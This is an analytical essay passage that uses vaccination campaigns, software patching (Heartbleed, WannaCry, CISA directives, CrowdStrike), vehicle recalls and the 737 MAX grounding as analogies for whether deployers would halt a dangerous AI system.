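In most vaccination campaigns, it is hard to tell whether parents are protecting their own child or other people's. A 2013 campaign in Israel came close to separating the two motives. Routine tests had found poliovirus in sewage in the south of the country, and the government asked parents to give an oral vaccine to children who had already received an injected one. The injected vaccine protected these children from paralysis, but only the oral vaccine would reliably stop them from passing on the virus. The oral vaccine can cause paralysis in about one in a million first doses, though not in children who have had the injections. Almost all the benefit of the campaign went to others, as it may when a deployer halts an AI system.

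About 79% of the children received the drops within a few weeks. Wells, Huppert and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel*, compared this result with two models, one in which parents were purely selfish and one in which they also cared about others. The second model was about 17 times more likely to produce the observed coverage. They estimated that parents who understood the campaign and wanted to help valued other people's welfare at 59% of their own. The average across the whole population, including those who gave no weight to others, was 23%.

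Only 55% of the parents surveyed understood that the campaign was meant to benefit others. The official slogan promised that two drops would protect the family, and most parents who agreed to the vaccine said they wanted to protect their child. Parents who misunderstood the campaign were more likely to take part. Wells and colleagues estimated that explaining it better could have lowered coverage unless at least 77% of parents were willing to act for others. Better information may therefore not increase participation in a precaution if some people take part because they misunderstand it.

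The same survey asked parents who had refused the vaccine to give their main reason. About 26% said that their child was already protected. A free-rider would give this answer, but so might a parent who didn't realise that other people were at risk. Another 16% cited concerns about the vaccine's safety. The remaining 58% had other reasons, so neither free-riding nor fear accounts for most of the refusals.

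### Do parents respond to outbreaks?

Outbreaks help to show why parents have not vaccinated their children. A free-rider should have the child vaccinated when the disease returns. A parent who distrusts the vaccine may still refuse it, and one who cannot get to the clinic still needs a more convenient appointment.

Oster (2016), in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, matched outbreaks of pertussis (whooping cough) in American counties with the vaccination records of children starting school. A large outbreak reduced the unvaccinated share by 1.2 percentage points, or 28%. Roughly a quarter of the families who would otherwise have skipped the vaccine therefore appeared to act as free-riders would, vaccinating once the risk rose.

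Even those who responded may not have been weighing their risk. Oster found that the response did not match any real change in the future risk of disease. The published version, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), concludes that the data best fit people who are "both myopic and irrational", and suggests that news of nearby cases makes the danger feel real. Vaccination increased more in states whose health departments directly coordinated the response to an outbreak, so publicity and organised clinics may matter as well as fear.

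*The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* found a similar effect in younger children. Babies were more likely to get their first pertussis vaccine on time if their state had an outbreak before they were born or in their first two months. Poorer and less educated families accounted for most of the response. Outbreaks also raised uptake of vaccines against other diseases, whose risk had presumably not changed. A likely explanation is that babies already at the clinic get the other injections too.

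### What mandates did

Mandates don't require anyone to know why parents refuse. California passed a law in 2015, after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, to end exemptions from school vaccination on grounds of personal belief, including religion. It took effect for the 2016–17 school year. Italy raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten in 2017, and France went from three to eleven for children born from January 2018 onwards. Official figures show coverage rising in all three places:

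| Mandate | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Kindergartners with all required vaccines | 92.8% (2015–16) | 95.6% (2016–17) |
| Italy | Two-year-olds with a first measles dose | 87.3% (2016) | 93.2% (2018) |
| France | Seven-month-olds with a first dose against meningitis C | 39% (born in 2017) | 76% (born in 2018) |

Before-and-after comparisons like these can give a mandate too much credit. California's coverage had already risen from 90.4% in the year before the table's first figure, and schools were becoming stricter about children they had provisionally admitted without all the required vaccines. A comparison with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path put the law's effect on measles coverage at about three percentage points, so the law does seem to have caused most of the rise. Some parents turned to medical exemptions instead, which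 rose from 0.2% to 0.5% of kindergartners in the law's first year.

Italy had a large measles outbreak in 2017, which might have led some parents to vaccinate their children even without a law. France had only recently begun to recommend the meningitis vaccine at that age, so coverage would probably have risen anyway, though perhaps not by 37 points in a year. Most French babies were already getting the long-established vaccines, so coverage for those had much less room to rise.

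None of this shows how many of the newly vaccinated children had parents who were free-riding, because a rule that keeps unvaccinated children out of nursery school also gets nervous, forgetful or busy parents to vaccinate.

### The United States since 2019

In the United States, by contrast, the share of kindergartners vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). All but 11 states were below 95%. The share of kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in the latest year alone, according to Axios's *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026). Medical exemptions account for none of the increase since 2019–20.

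The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that collects these figures, described them more positively in August 2026, saying that vaccination rates "remained high" and had declined by 0.1 percent (CDC, 2026). That is a fair description of a single year, but six years of decline have taken national MMR coverage close to the threshold for measles or below it. Measles can also spread in local clusters of unvaccinated children even if national coverage is above the threshold.

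Measles has meanwhile returned. HealthDay's *Kindergarten Vaccine Exemptions Hit Record High, New CDC Data Shows* reports 2,566 confirmed cases by 14 August 2026, already more than the 2,289 in all of 2025. If free-riding were the main cause of the decline in vaccination, exemptions should start to fall as the disease becomes more common, but so far they have risen. The response may be slow, since most kindergartners were due their first measles dose several years earlier, but growing distrust of vaccines fits the figures better than free-riding does.

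Inconvenience also seems to matter. About 7.6% of kindergartners had no record of full MMR vaccination, but only 4.2% had an exemption from any vaccine, so at least 3.4% had neither the record nor an exemption. Their parents may have missed an appointment or lost a form, and some of the children may be vaccinated.

Outbreaks led California to tighten its vaccination rules, but they evidently don't have this effect everywhere. Texas made it easier for parents to get school exemptions in 2025, even though it had reported more than half of the country's measles cases that year, according to Dayton Daily News' *National childhood vaccination rates fall again as exemptions set another record*.

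### From vaccines to AI systems

Vaccination protects the person who gets it even if everyone else refuses, but a deployer that halts its AI system is still exposed to accidents in the systems that keep running. Because the vaccine protects directly, it becomes more attractive as coverage falls and an unvaccinated person's risk rises, so the decline tends to correct itself. In the running example, however, a deployer has slightly less reason to halt when its rivals are careless.

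Herd immunity can also withstand a few refusals. With an R0 of 15, measles still dies out if one person in fifteen lacks immunity. The running example has no such margin, because even if nine of the ten systems are halted, the tenth still has a 2% chance of causing an accident that hurts everybody. And vaccination has no equivalent of displacement, because when one child is vaccinated, no other child starts passing on the infections that the first would have spread.

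The Israeli campaign is a closer match, because the benefit went mostly to others, and it gives some grounds for hope. In the running example, a deployer would halt even with all nine others running if it valued other people's losses at just over 8% of its own. The average for Israelis was 23%. But giving a child a few drops of vaccine is little trouble for a parent, while a company that halts gives up income that its shareholders expect, and nobody has measured how much weight companies give to strangers' losses. The people whom an AI accident would hurt often have no way to protect themselves. Laboratory players were more generous when others were in that position, but the effect may be weaker for a board of directors that never meets the people at risk.

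The number of decision-makers also matters. One family among millions has almost no effect on national vaccination coverage and cannot negotiate with the rest, so governments rely on social norms and on checks when children start school. A dozen AI laboratories can negotiate, and their number is closer to that of the students in the flu experiment, who were in groups of eight to ten and still free-rode to some extent even though they could watch one another's choices. The thousands of banks and hospitals that buy AI systems are more like the parents. They may well copy what similar organisations do, which could spread a halt quickly or keep everyone's systems running, but they face no equivalent of the school check, where an official would notice that a dangerous system was still switched on.

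## What software patching shows

Organisations deciding whether to install a software patch face a choice much like the parents'. Their decisions are easier to observe, because researchers can scan the internet for machines that are still vulnerable.

A patch is a change that repairs a fault in a program. The most urgent patches close vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let attackers steal data or take control of a machine. The company that makes the software usually writes the patch, but customers often have to install it themselves. Installing it takes staff time and may mean restarting a server that people are using. A patch can also break other programs that relied on the old version, so careful organisations test it first. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) describes the extensive planning, downtime and rigorous testing involved in patching industrial control systems.

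An organisation that leaves a machine unpatched puts others at risk as well as itself. Attackers can use the machine to flood websites with traffic or to break into the systems of the organisation's business partners. A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, can carry out such attacks without human help. Like a vaccine, a patch protects its user even if nobody else installs it. A patched machine can also be used again, unlike an AI system that has been halted.

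### Who patches when patching is costly

August and Tunca (2006), in *Network software security and user incentives*, modelled people who share a piece of software and value it differently. Each person can do without the software, use it and pay c to patch it, or use it and stay exposed. Let v be the value of the software to a user, u the share of all potential users who run it unpatched, and ρ a measure of how likely and how damaging attacks are. An exposed user expects to lose ρuv, so a user patches if

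ρuv > c

The loss grows with v because people who rely heavily on the software have more to lose, so only heavy users patch. Patching is also a strategic substitute, since each person who patches lowers u and makes it safer for others to stay unpatched.

Suppose the software is free, users' valuations of it are spread evenly from 0 to 100, patching costs 10 and ρ is 0.4. Half of the users then stay exposed. An exposed user expects to lose 20% of the software's value to them, so patching saves more than it costs only for people who value the software above 50.

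August and Tunca compared this outcome with three policies: mandatory patching, a rebate for users who patch, and a tax on everyone who uses the software. In the example, the average net benefit per potential user is as follows, with rebates and taxes counted as transfers rather than costs:

| Policy | Patching costs 10, ρ = 0.4 | Patching costs 40, ρ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Users decide for themselves | 42.5 | 20.0 |
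| Mandatory patching | 40.5 | 18.0 |
| Best rebate | 42.7 | 20.9 |
| Best tax | 42.5 | 21.6 |

The mandate does worst in both columns. Someone who values the software at 5 gives it up rather than pay 10 to patch it, and someone who values it at 15 pays 10 to prevent less than 10 in harm. A rebate persuades only the users who were already close to patching. A tax makes the users who value the software least stop using it, and they would never have patched it.

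The general results for free software follow the same pattern. *Network Software Security and User Incentives* finds that a tax works best unless patching costs and risk are both low, in which case a rebate does. For software sold at a profit, a rebate works best when costs and risk are both high, and leaving users alone works best when either is low. In *Government Technology*, Tunca advised software companies to spend money on good patches and let people make their own decisions.

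This case against mandates assumes that the victims are other users of the same software, who could have protected themselves by patching. It leaves out harm to outsiders who can't do that, such as patients whose hospital loses its computers. In the table's first column, a mandate would beat leaving users alone if the exposed machines also did more than 2 of harm to outsiders per potential user. In the running example, outsiders bear 60% of the harm from an AI accident, so the model gives little reason to rule out mandatory halts.

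### WannaCry and Heartbleed

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in how Windows shares files. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool that exploited the flaw. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a worm called WannaCry used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding a ransom. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

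Each infected machine spread the worm to others, so the organisations that had not patched harmed outsiders, but they also lost their own files and days of work. Many would surely have installed the patch if they had foreseen this, which suggests that they misjudged the danger or couldn't act in time. Some were running versions of Windows so old that Microsoft released a free patch for them only after the attack began.

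Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, shows in more detail how quickly people patch. It became public on 7 April 2014 and let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were vulnerable at first. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned the whole internet on four consecutive days and found 1.76 million vulnerable servers on 10 April and 1.47 million on 13 April. Over those days, the daily drop shrank from about 164,000 servers to 36,000. Other scans showed that patching had almost stopped after two weeks, and about 3% of the million most popular sites were still vulnerable nearly two months after the announcement.

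Many operators also completed only part of the fix. Because attackers might have stolen a site's encryption keys, its operator needed to replace the certificate that proved the site's identity and cancel the old one. Three weeks after the announcement, operators had yet to replace over 73% of the vulnerable certificates and to cancel over 87%, according to *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014). Cancellations dropped sharply at weekends, as one would expect if a shortage of staff time caused part of the delay.

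Researchers then tested whether operators didn't know that they were vulnerable. They emailed the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines in two waves, using the second as a comparison group. Before the second wave went out, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. A single email raised patching by 47%, even though newspapers around the world had reported the flaw three weeks earlier. The email didn't change who would bear the harm, so ignorance or inattention must have held many of these operators back. But about 60% of the first group had still not patched.

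### Patching is getting slower

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives further figures from Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) adds the share that organisations had not begun to fix.

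| Measure, for vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Still open 28 days after CISA listed them | 27% | 35% |
| Fixed before CISA listed them | 16.6% | 12.1% |

The decline doesn't seem to come from reduced effort. Abbasi reports that organisations closed more cases (each being one vulnerability on one machine) than in any earlier year, and that the median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days. But the number of cases rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. As Sistany points out, the nine-day median covers only closed cases, so it can hold steady while organisations close a smaller share of the total.

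Even well-run organisations fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week, according to Verizon's report, as quoted by the security company runZero. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the limit for processes that depend on human approval. Qualys and runZero both sell products for this problem, so they have an interest in describing it as beyond the reach of ordinary staff. Still, organisations close more cases every year, which one would not expect if most were leaving the work to others.

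### What compulsion did

The catalogue began as part of CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a November 2021 order that required US civilian federal agencies to fix every vulnerability listed. The usual deadline was two weeks, or six months if the vulnerability had received its official identifier before 2021. Agencies had to report their progress, and CISA granted no waivers. If an agency could not fix a machine in time, it had to take the machine off its network, so the order worked as a mandated halt for that machine.

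The order carried no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Two weeks was also a long time compared with how quickly attackers acted. According to CISA's figures, they had started using half of the vulnerabilities they ever exploited within two days of disclosure.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study by the security-ratings company Bitsight, gives the best comparison between federal agencies and other organisations. Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations for about a fifth of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue. On average, organisations fixed 40% of them by CISA's deadline, which bound only the federal agencies. Those agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet it.

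Selection could explain part of this gap. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) notes that CISA's choice of vulnerabilities reflects the needs of federal agencies. The catalogue may therefore favour products that agencies know well. Agencies may also have more security staff than the average organisation in the comparison. Speed varied widely among organisations that the order did not bind. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that technology and financial firms were the fastest and non-profits the slowest, so the size of the gap depends on which organisations are compared with the agencies. CISA also gave agencies scans, alerts and a shared dashboard along with the order, and these tools might have sped up patching even if it had been voluntary.

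Edwards also found that organisations took a median of 175 days to fix vulnerabilities in the catalogue and 621 days to fix others. This difference is even weaker evidence of the effect of compulsion, because CISA lists a vulnerability only if attackers have used it and a clear remedy exists, and both would speed up repairs without any order. A better test would follow the same vulnerabilities in federal agencies and in similar organisations outside the order, such as state governments, before and after CISA listed them. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to think the order helped, but the 63% is probably too high an estimate of its effect.

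In June 2026 CISA replaced the order with one that sorts vulnerabilities by four criteria: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the vulnerability is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much damage they could then do (CISA, 2026). Agencies have three days to fix, disable or disconnect machines with the most serious problems and two weeks for many other vulnerabilities, while some can wait until the next major upgrade. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, attributes the three-day deadline partly to hackers' use of AI. According to the security company Tenable, only 1% of cases at one large agency fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade. Unlike the old order, which applied its deadlines to the whole catalogue, the new one allows for limited staff.

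### Automatic updates and the CrowdStrike failure

Automatic updates take most of the decision away from the user. Many web browsers download their own patches, so staying exposed takes more effort than patching. In the earlier example of free software, cutting the cost of patching from 10 to 1 would reduce the share of users who stay exposed from 50% to about 16%, with no mandate or tax.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act calls for automatic security updates where applicable, kept separate from updates that add new features, according to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The separation should help with users who put off security updates because they don't want their software to change. *Designing User Incentives For Cybersecurity* proposes selling a premium version to organisations that want to choose whether and when to patch, and a cheaper version that updates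 automatically to everyone else.

A bad automatic update, however, can cause the same failure on many machines at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to customers of Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The file contained new instructions for spotting attacks, not a patch, and it reached even customers who had chosen to stay one version behind for safety.

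These machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but large organisations that many people depend on had bought the same security software. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and watched what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Software makers often release updates in stages for this reason. Given the choice, each customer would prefer to let others go first, as in the volunteer's dilemma. In a staged release, the software maker picks the first group, and everyone else waits a little longer for the update's protection.

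A provider that withdraws an AI model from every customer at once could likewise leave many hospitals without it. Withdrawing it in stages would give them time to switch to something else, but it would also leave a dangerous system running for longer.

### Is slow patching free-riding?

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* explains slow patching much as the basic argument explains a failure to halt. Users bear the cost of patching, while others get part of the benefit. This is probably true of some home computers, whose owners may never notice that criminals are using the machines to attack someone else.

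Free-riding explains slow patching less well in large organisations, because they have much to lose themselves. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report, and 48% of breaches involved ransomware, which can leave a company unable to work. If organisations patch slowly even when they would be the main victims, free-riding can't be the whole explanation.

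The other explanations have better evidence. The Heartbleed emails showed that many operators needed to be notified. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) blames limited resources, the risk that updates will disrupt operations, and incomplete records of the software an organisation runs. Fear of breakage can also grow over time. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) observes that patches which cause unexpected problems damage the reputation of patching. The CrowdStrike failure probably added to that damage.

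But a shortage of staff can itself result from free-riding. A company decides how many security staff to hire by weighing their salaries against its own likely losses, ignoring losses to others. The team may then fall behind however hard it works, even though nobody on it decided to leave a dangerous machine unpatched. One could test this by checking whether companies hire more security staff once they have to pay for harm to others, or once their insurers charge more for slow patching.

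The same distinction applies to a bank that fails to halt a faulty AI system. If the bank has no list of which products use the system, a fine for each late halt would do little in the first week, but over a few years the bank might make the list to avoid being fined.

### Vulnerabilities found by AI

In April 2026 Anthropic's security researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Sistany argues that finding flaws no longer requires scarce expertise, and that the hard part is now fixing them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how the volume of reports has overwhelmed the people who handle them, causing some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for the widely used tool cURL.

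AI is also getting better at writing patches. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the vulnerabilities in some tests, but those tests use bugs that someone has already located and described. Much of the remaining work is checking that a patch breaks nothing, adapting it to older versions and persuading customers to install it. Sistany concedes that no published cost breakdown establishes how much each step matters.

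Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the 2025 data predate the surge in AI-assisted research, so that year's worsening figures are not evidence of this change. The change is already affecting deadlines, however. When attackers were exploiting flaws in the web programming language PHP in October 2026, CISA gave federal agencies only until that Thursday to address them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

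When flaws are cheap to find, software companies also have less excuse for not knowing about them. A company that scans its product before release may find hundreds of flaws, fix the easy ones and ship the rest. Customers can't see what it left unfixed, so they can't demand a lower price or choose a safer product. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, but it doesn't require them to fix vulnerabilities until December 2027. A company that knowingly ships a serious flaw fits the premises of the basic argument much better than an overworked hospital IT department does, because it understands the danger, saves money by leaving the flaw in place and passes most of the risk to others. An AI provider that finds a fault in private testing and releases the model anyway is in much the same position.

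## What product recalls and aircraft groundings show

When a manufacturer finds a dangerous fault in a product it has already sold, both the manufacturer and the product's owners have to act. The manufacturer decides whether to announce a recall, and each owner then decides whether to have the product repaired, return it or throw it away. In the case of AI, the provider corresponds to the manufacturer and the deployer to the owner.

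An owner who ignores a recall is free-riding only if the repair protects other people. Some repairs do and some don't, as examples from the Bundestag's *Fahrzeugrückrufe im Jahr 2017* (2018), a list of vehicle recalls in Germany, illustrate:

| Fault | Vehicles | Who is mainly in danger | Is ignoring the recall free-riding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda airbag that can throw out metal particles | 113,359 | People in the car | No |
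| BMW child-seat bracket that can break | 29,258 | Usually the owner's own child | Hardly |
| Mercedes-Benz brake booster that can fail | 103,439 | People in the car and around it | Partly |
| Scania truck steering rod that can break | 42,467 | The driver and everyone nearby | Partly |
| Opel glass roof that can fall into traffic | 15,171 | Drivers behind | Yes |
| Audi software that breaks emissions limits | 37,818 | Anyone who breathes the exhaust | Yes |

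The emissions recalls at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi are the clearest case. The companies had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and the usual repair was new software. Autocar's *Unfixed Dieselgate-affected Volkswagens to be deregistered in Germany* describes a test on one Volkswagen Touran, in which the repair cut nitrogen oxides by almost half but increased fuel use. The owner would pay for the extra fuel, while everyone else would breathe cleaner air. Volkswagen insisted that the repair had no ill effects, and the German regulator backed the company, but an owner who believed the reports of higher fuel use had a selfish reason to refuse the repair.

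### How many owners comply

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls. It defines the completion rate as the share of recalled vehicles that the maker has repaired or found to need no repair, excluding those exported, stolen or scrapped. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the average completion rate was 73.4% for vehicle recalls issued in 2024, up from 67.0% for 2023 and 61.5% for 2021.

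The completion rate is lower if large recalls count for more than small ones. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that the major makers had fixed 61% of the light vehicles they recalled from 2010 to 2022 by the fifth quarter of reporting. It tested thirteen possible predictors of a recall's completion rate and kept the best three: the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer, and the delay before a repair was available.

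Owners brought in about 84% of recalled vehicles for repair when the oldest vehicle in the recall was no more than three years old. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, while old ones change hands and end up at independent garages. Makers that offered a repair within 60 days could expect to fix roughly 80% of the vehicles, compared with about 50% for those that took more than a year.

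Recall completion also depends on whether the maker can find the owner. Tyres, child seats and other equipment each had average completion rates below 40% for recalls issued from 2021 to 2023. NHTSA attributes the gap with vehicles mainly to vehicle registration, which gives car makers a reliable list of owners.

Perceived danger is harder to test. NHTSA checked whether the risk description mentioned a crash, a fire or a death, and none of these words was among the best predictors. But the words are a poor measure of danger, because even a notice about a misprinted tyre-pressure label may mention a crash. The agency has no data on how risky owners thought the fault was, or on their incomes.

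Figures for other consumer products are lower and less reliable. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives a correction rate of 65% across 865 closed cases, but this includes stock that makers and shops still held and could easily pull. For products already in people's homes, the campaign group Kids In Danger found a rate of only 22%, according to *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (2024). The group's *Recall Reality* (2024) states that it requested records on 96 recalls of children's products from 2022 and received usable reports on 34. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate of 6% to 10% for recalled products in general, and attributes this to ignorance, indifference and the bother of getting a refund.

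These rates probably understate how many owners act on a recall, since someone who throws away a cheap toy seldom tells the manufacturer. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that the correction rate alone may not accurately measure a recall's effectiveness. Still, some owners knowingly keep the product, and the CPSC has noted that consumers may keep using it, perhaps more carefully, if they think the risk is low.

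None of the main predictors of recall completion depends on whether the fault endangers the owner or somebody else. If free-riding were the main problem, owners should respond much better to faults that could kill them. Takata airbags could kill owners, yet their recalls went unusually badly. Mercedes-Benz completed 12.2% of its Takata repairs by the fifth quarter, compared with 70.2% of its other recall repairs, though the Takata cars were often old and replacement parts were scarce.

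Reminders help, as they did with Heartbleed. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) reports that a US regulator's online advertising campaign raised the number of vehicles fixed by an average of 20,712 per recall over its first four quarters. That figure excludes airbag recalls, where the effect was larger. This again suggests ignorance or inattention rather than free-riding.

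### Do recalls prevent accidents?

Owners would lose nothing by ignoring an unnecessary recall. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011), in *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, tested whether American car recalls make driving safer. Their surveys covered different drivers in different years, so they grouped drivers by car model and tracked each group's accidents over time as if it were a single driver.

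A 10% rise in a vehicle model's recall rate reduced that model's accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. The effect was larger for recalls that the authorities classed as hazardous. It was much weaker for accidents that only damaged property, and especially strong for injury accidents in which the recalled model was probably at fault, which suggests that some of the benefit goes to other road users.

Car models whose owners complied with recalls more often also had fewer accidents in the following years. The repairs may explain this, but people who answer recall letters may also be more careful drivers. Bae and Benítez-Silva suggest letting insurers consider recall repairs when setting prices.

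### Why makers wait

Car makers start most recalls without much prompting, partly because ignoring a known defect could bring lawsuits. In 2025 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, influenced 123 of 997 recalls, but those covered half of the 31 million vehicles and other items recalled, up from 27% in 2024. Makers may be slower to admit to the most expensive faults, or the agency may investigate the faults that affect the most vehicles first.

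Carmakers also have a reason to avoid being the first to announce a recall. *Hiding in the Herd* examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years, using a statistical model in which each recall can temporarily make others more likely. It found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and contained between seven and eight recalls after the first. The stock market penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67% larger than for those that followed.

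The first recall in a cluster therefore resembles volunteering in the volunteer's dilemma, because it makes recalls cheaper for everyone else. For the next few weeks, recalls are complements, meaning that each one gives other companies more reason to issue their own. The same could happen with AI systems if investors saw the first provider to admit a fault as incompetent but the fifth as normal.

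The clusters don't prove that makers plan them. A bad part from a shared supplier can force several makers to act at once, and one company's recall may prompt another's engineers to look harder at their own cars. George Ball, one of the researchers, said firms were delaying "either consciously or unconsciously", according to the Kelley School of Business.

A maker can also delay a recall for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that vehicle makers put off large safety recalls until they had refinanced debt that was about to come due. The timelines they gave NHTSA fit this pattern. An agreement among them to recall together would not have removed that motive.

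### Takata airbags in Australia

The largest car recall in history involved about 100 million vehicles with airbags made by the Japanese company Takata. Heat, humidity and age can make the airbags' inflators explode too forcefully and fire metal fragments at the people inside. Australia tried a voluntary recall and then a compulsory one.

Australia's voluntary recall of vehicles with Takata airbags began in 2009. By February 2018, manufacturers had recalled 2.7 million vehicles and replaced airbags in 1.7 million of them, or 63%, according to the Australian Treasury's *Compulsory recall of vehicles fitted with defective Takata airbags* (2018). Another 1.3 million affected vehicles were not yet under recall. Replacement rates ranged from 36% to over 84% across companies, Just Auto reported.

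Manufacturers and owners were both holding up repairs. The minister said that some manufacturers had not done enough, while manufacturers complained that about a million owners had not brought their cars in. Some manufacturers wanted state governments to refuse to re-register those cars, according to GoAuto (2018). Others disputed the danger. CarAdvice's *Australia's Takata recall* describes a letter in which Volkswagen's Australian business said that its cars either lacked the inflators or were safe. Holden, owned by General Motors, wanted to finish its tests before deciding. These companies may have been sincere, but a company trying to save money could have said the same things.

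The government made the recall compulsory on 28 February 2018, with a deadline at the end of 2020. Makers had to find and replace the airbags on a schedule that put the most dangerous first. In the three months from July 2018 they replaced more than 350,000, according to the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator. That was roughly six times the quarterly average since 2009, although there were far fewer recalled cars to fix in the early years.

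The ACCC's *Car manufacturers complete 99.9 per cent of Takata airbag recall* gives the final result for 3.06 million vehicles, but its headline figure includes about 312,000 that never got a new airbag:

| Reason the maker could close the case without a repair | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Written off or stolen | 118,020 |
| Unregistered for more than two years | 94,927 |
| Owner did not respond | 58,198 |
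| Maker could not contact the owner | 40,741 |

Makers replaced the airbags in about 90% of the vehicles, or 96.5% if the calculation leaves out those that were written off, stolen or long unregistered. Even the lower figure is far above 63%. Besides the rules for makers, the compulsory stage brought a national publicity campaign and state sanctions on the registration of unrepaired cars. These totals don't show which of the three raised the replacement rate most.

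Free-riding by owners can't have been the main obstacle, because the fault mostly endangered the people in the car. In March 2019 more than 8,800 vehicles still had the worst type of airbag, the "alpha", which had up to a 50% chance of going off wrongly in a crash. The ACCC told owners not to drive those vehicles. Compulsion worked on people who hadn't accepted a free repair even though it was in their own interest.

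### Taking unrepaired cars off the road

Germany can stop an owner from driving a car with an unrepaired fault. The maker regularly sends the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) a list of vehicles still unrepaired. The KBA can pass their identification numbers to local registration offices, which decide whether to ban each car from the road. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the KBA (2020) said it had sent these offices 1,538 letters in one Audi recall, over a faulty connection that could disable stability control.

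A ban comes only after a warning. In a case decided by the administrative court in Regensburg (VG Regensburg, 2023), a local office wrote to a car owner in August 2021, giving the owner two weeks to get the repair done and send in the workshop's confirmation. If the owner didn't, the office would issue a formal order, with fees and the threat of enforcement.

Germany also used this power in the diesel recalls, in which owners did have a reason to free-ride. By August 2018, officials in Hamburg and Munich had taken several Audis and Volkswagens off the road, according to The Truth About Cars' *Germany Tells Owners of Cheating Volkswagen Diesels to Get Their Cars Neutered* (2018). A few bans can influence many other owners, because a car that uses slightly more fuel is better than one they can't drive. The system depends on a complete register of cars and owners, and no country has such a register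 for AI systems.

### The 737 MAX, day by day

In an aircraft grounding, the airline is the deployer and the manufacturer is the provider. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to data from a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to the crash of a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018, which killed 189 people. Nobody grounded the aircraft after the crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond if the plane kept pushing its nose down, and Boeing began to rewrite the software.

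On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its remaining MAX aircraft that day, and Cayman Airways stopped flying its two.

On Monday China ordered its airlines to ground their 96 aircraft by 6 p.m. Its regulator pointed out that both planes that crashed were nearly new and had just taken off. Indonesia also grounded the aircraft. Several airlines, including Aeroméxico and Brazil's Gol, stopped flying it without waiting for an order. The FAA told other countries' regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy.

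Singapore, Australia and Malaysia closed their airspace to the MAX on Tuesday. Britain followed, then several other European countries, and by evening the European Union's regulator had suspended MAX flights across the bloc. India announced a ban that night. The FAA said its review had found no basis for a grounding, and American, Southwest and United kept flying the plane. The union for American's flight attendants asked the airline to consider stopping.

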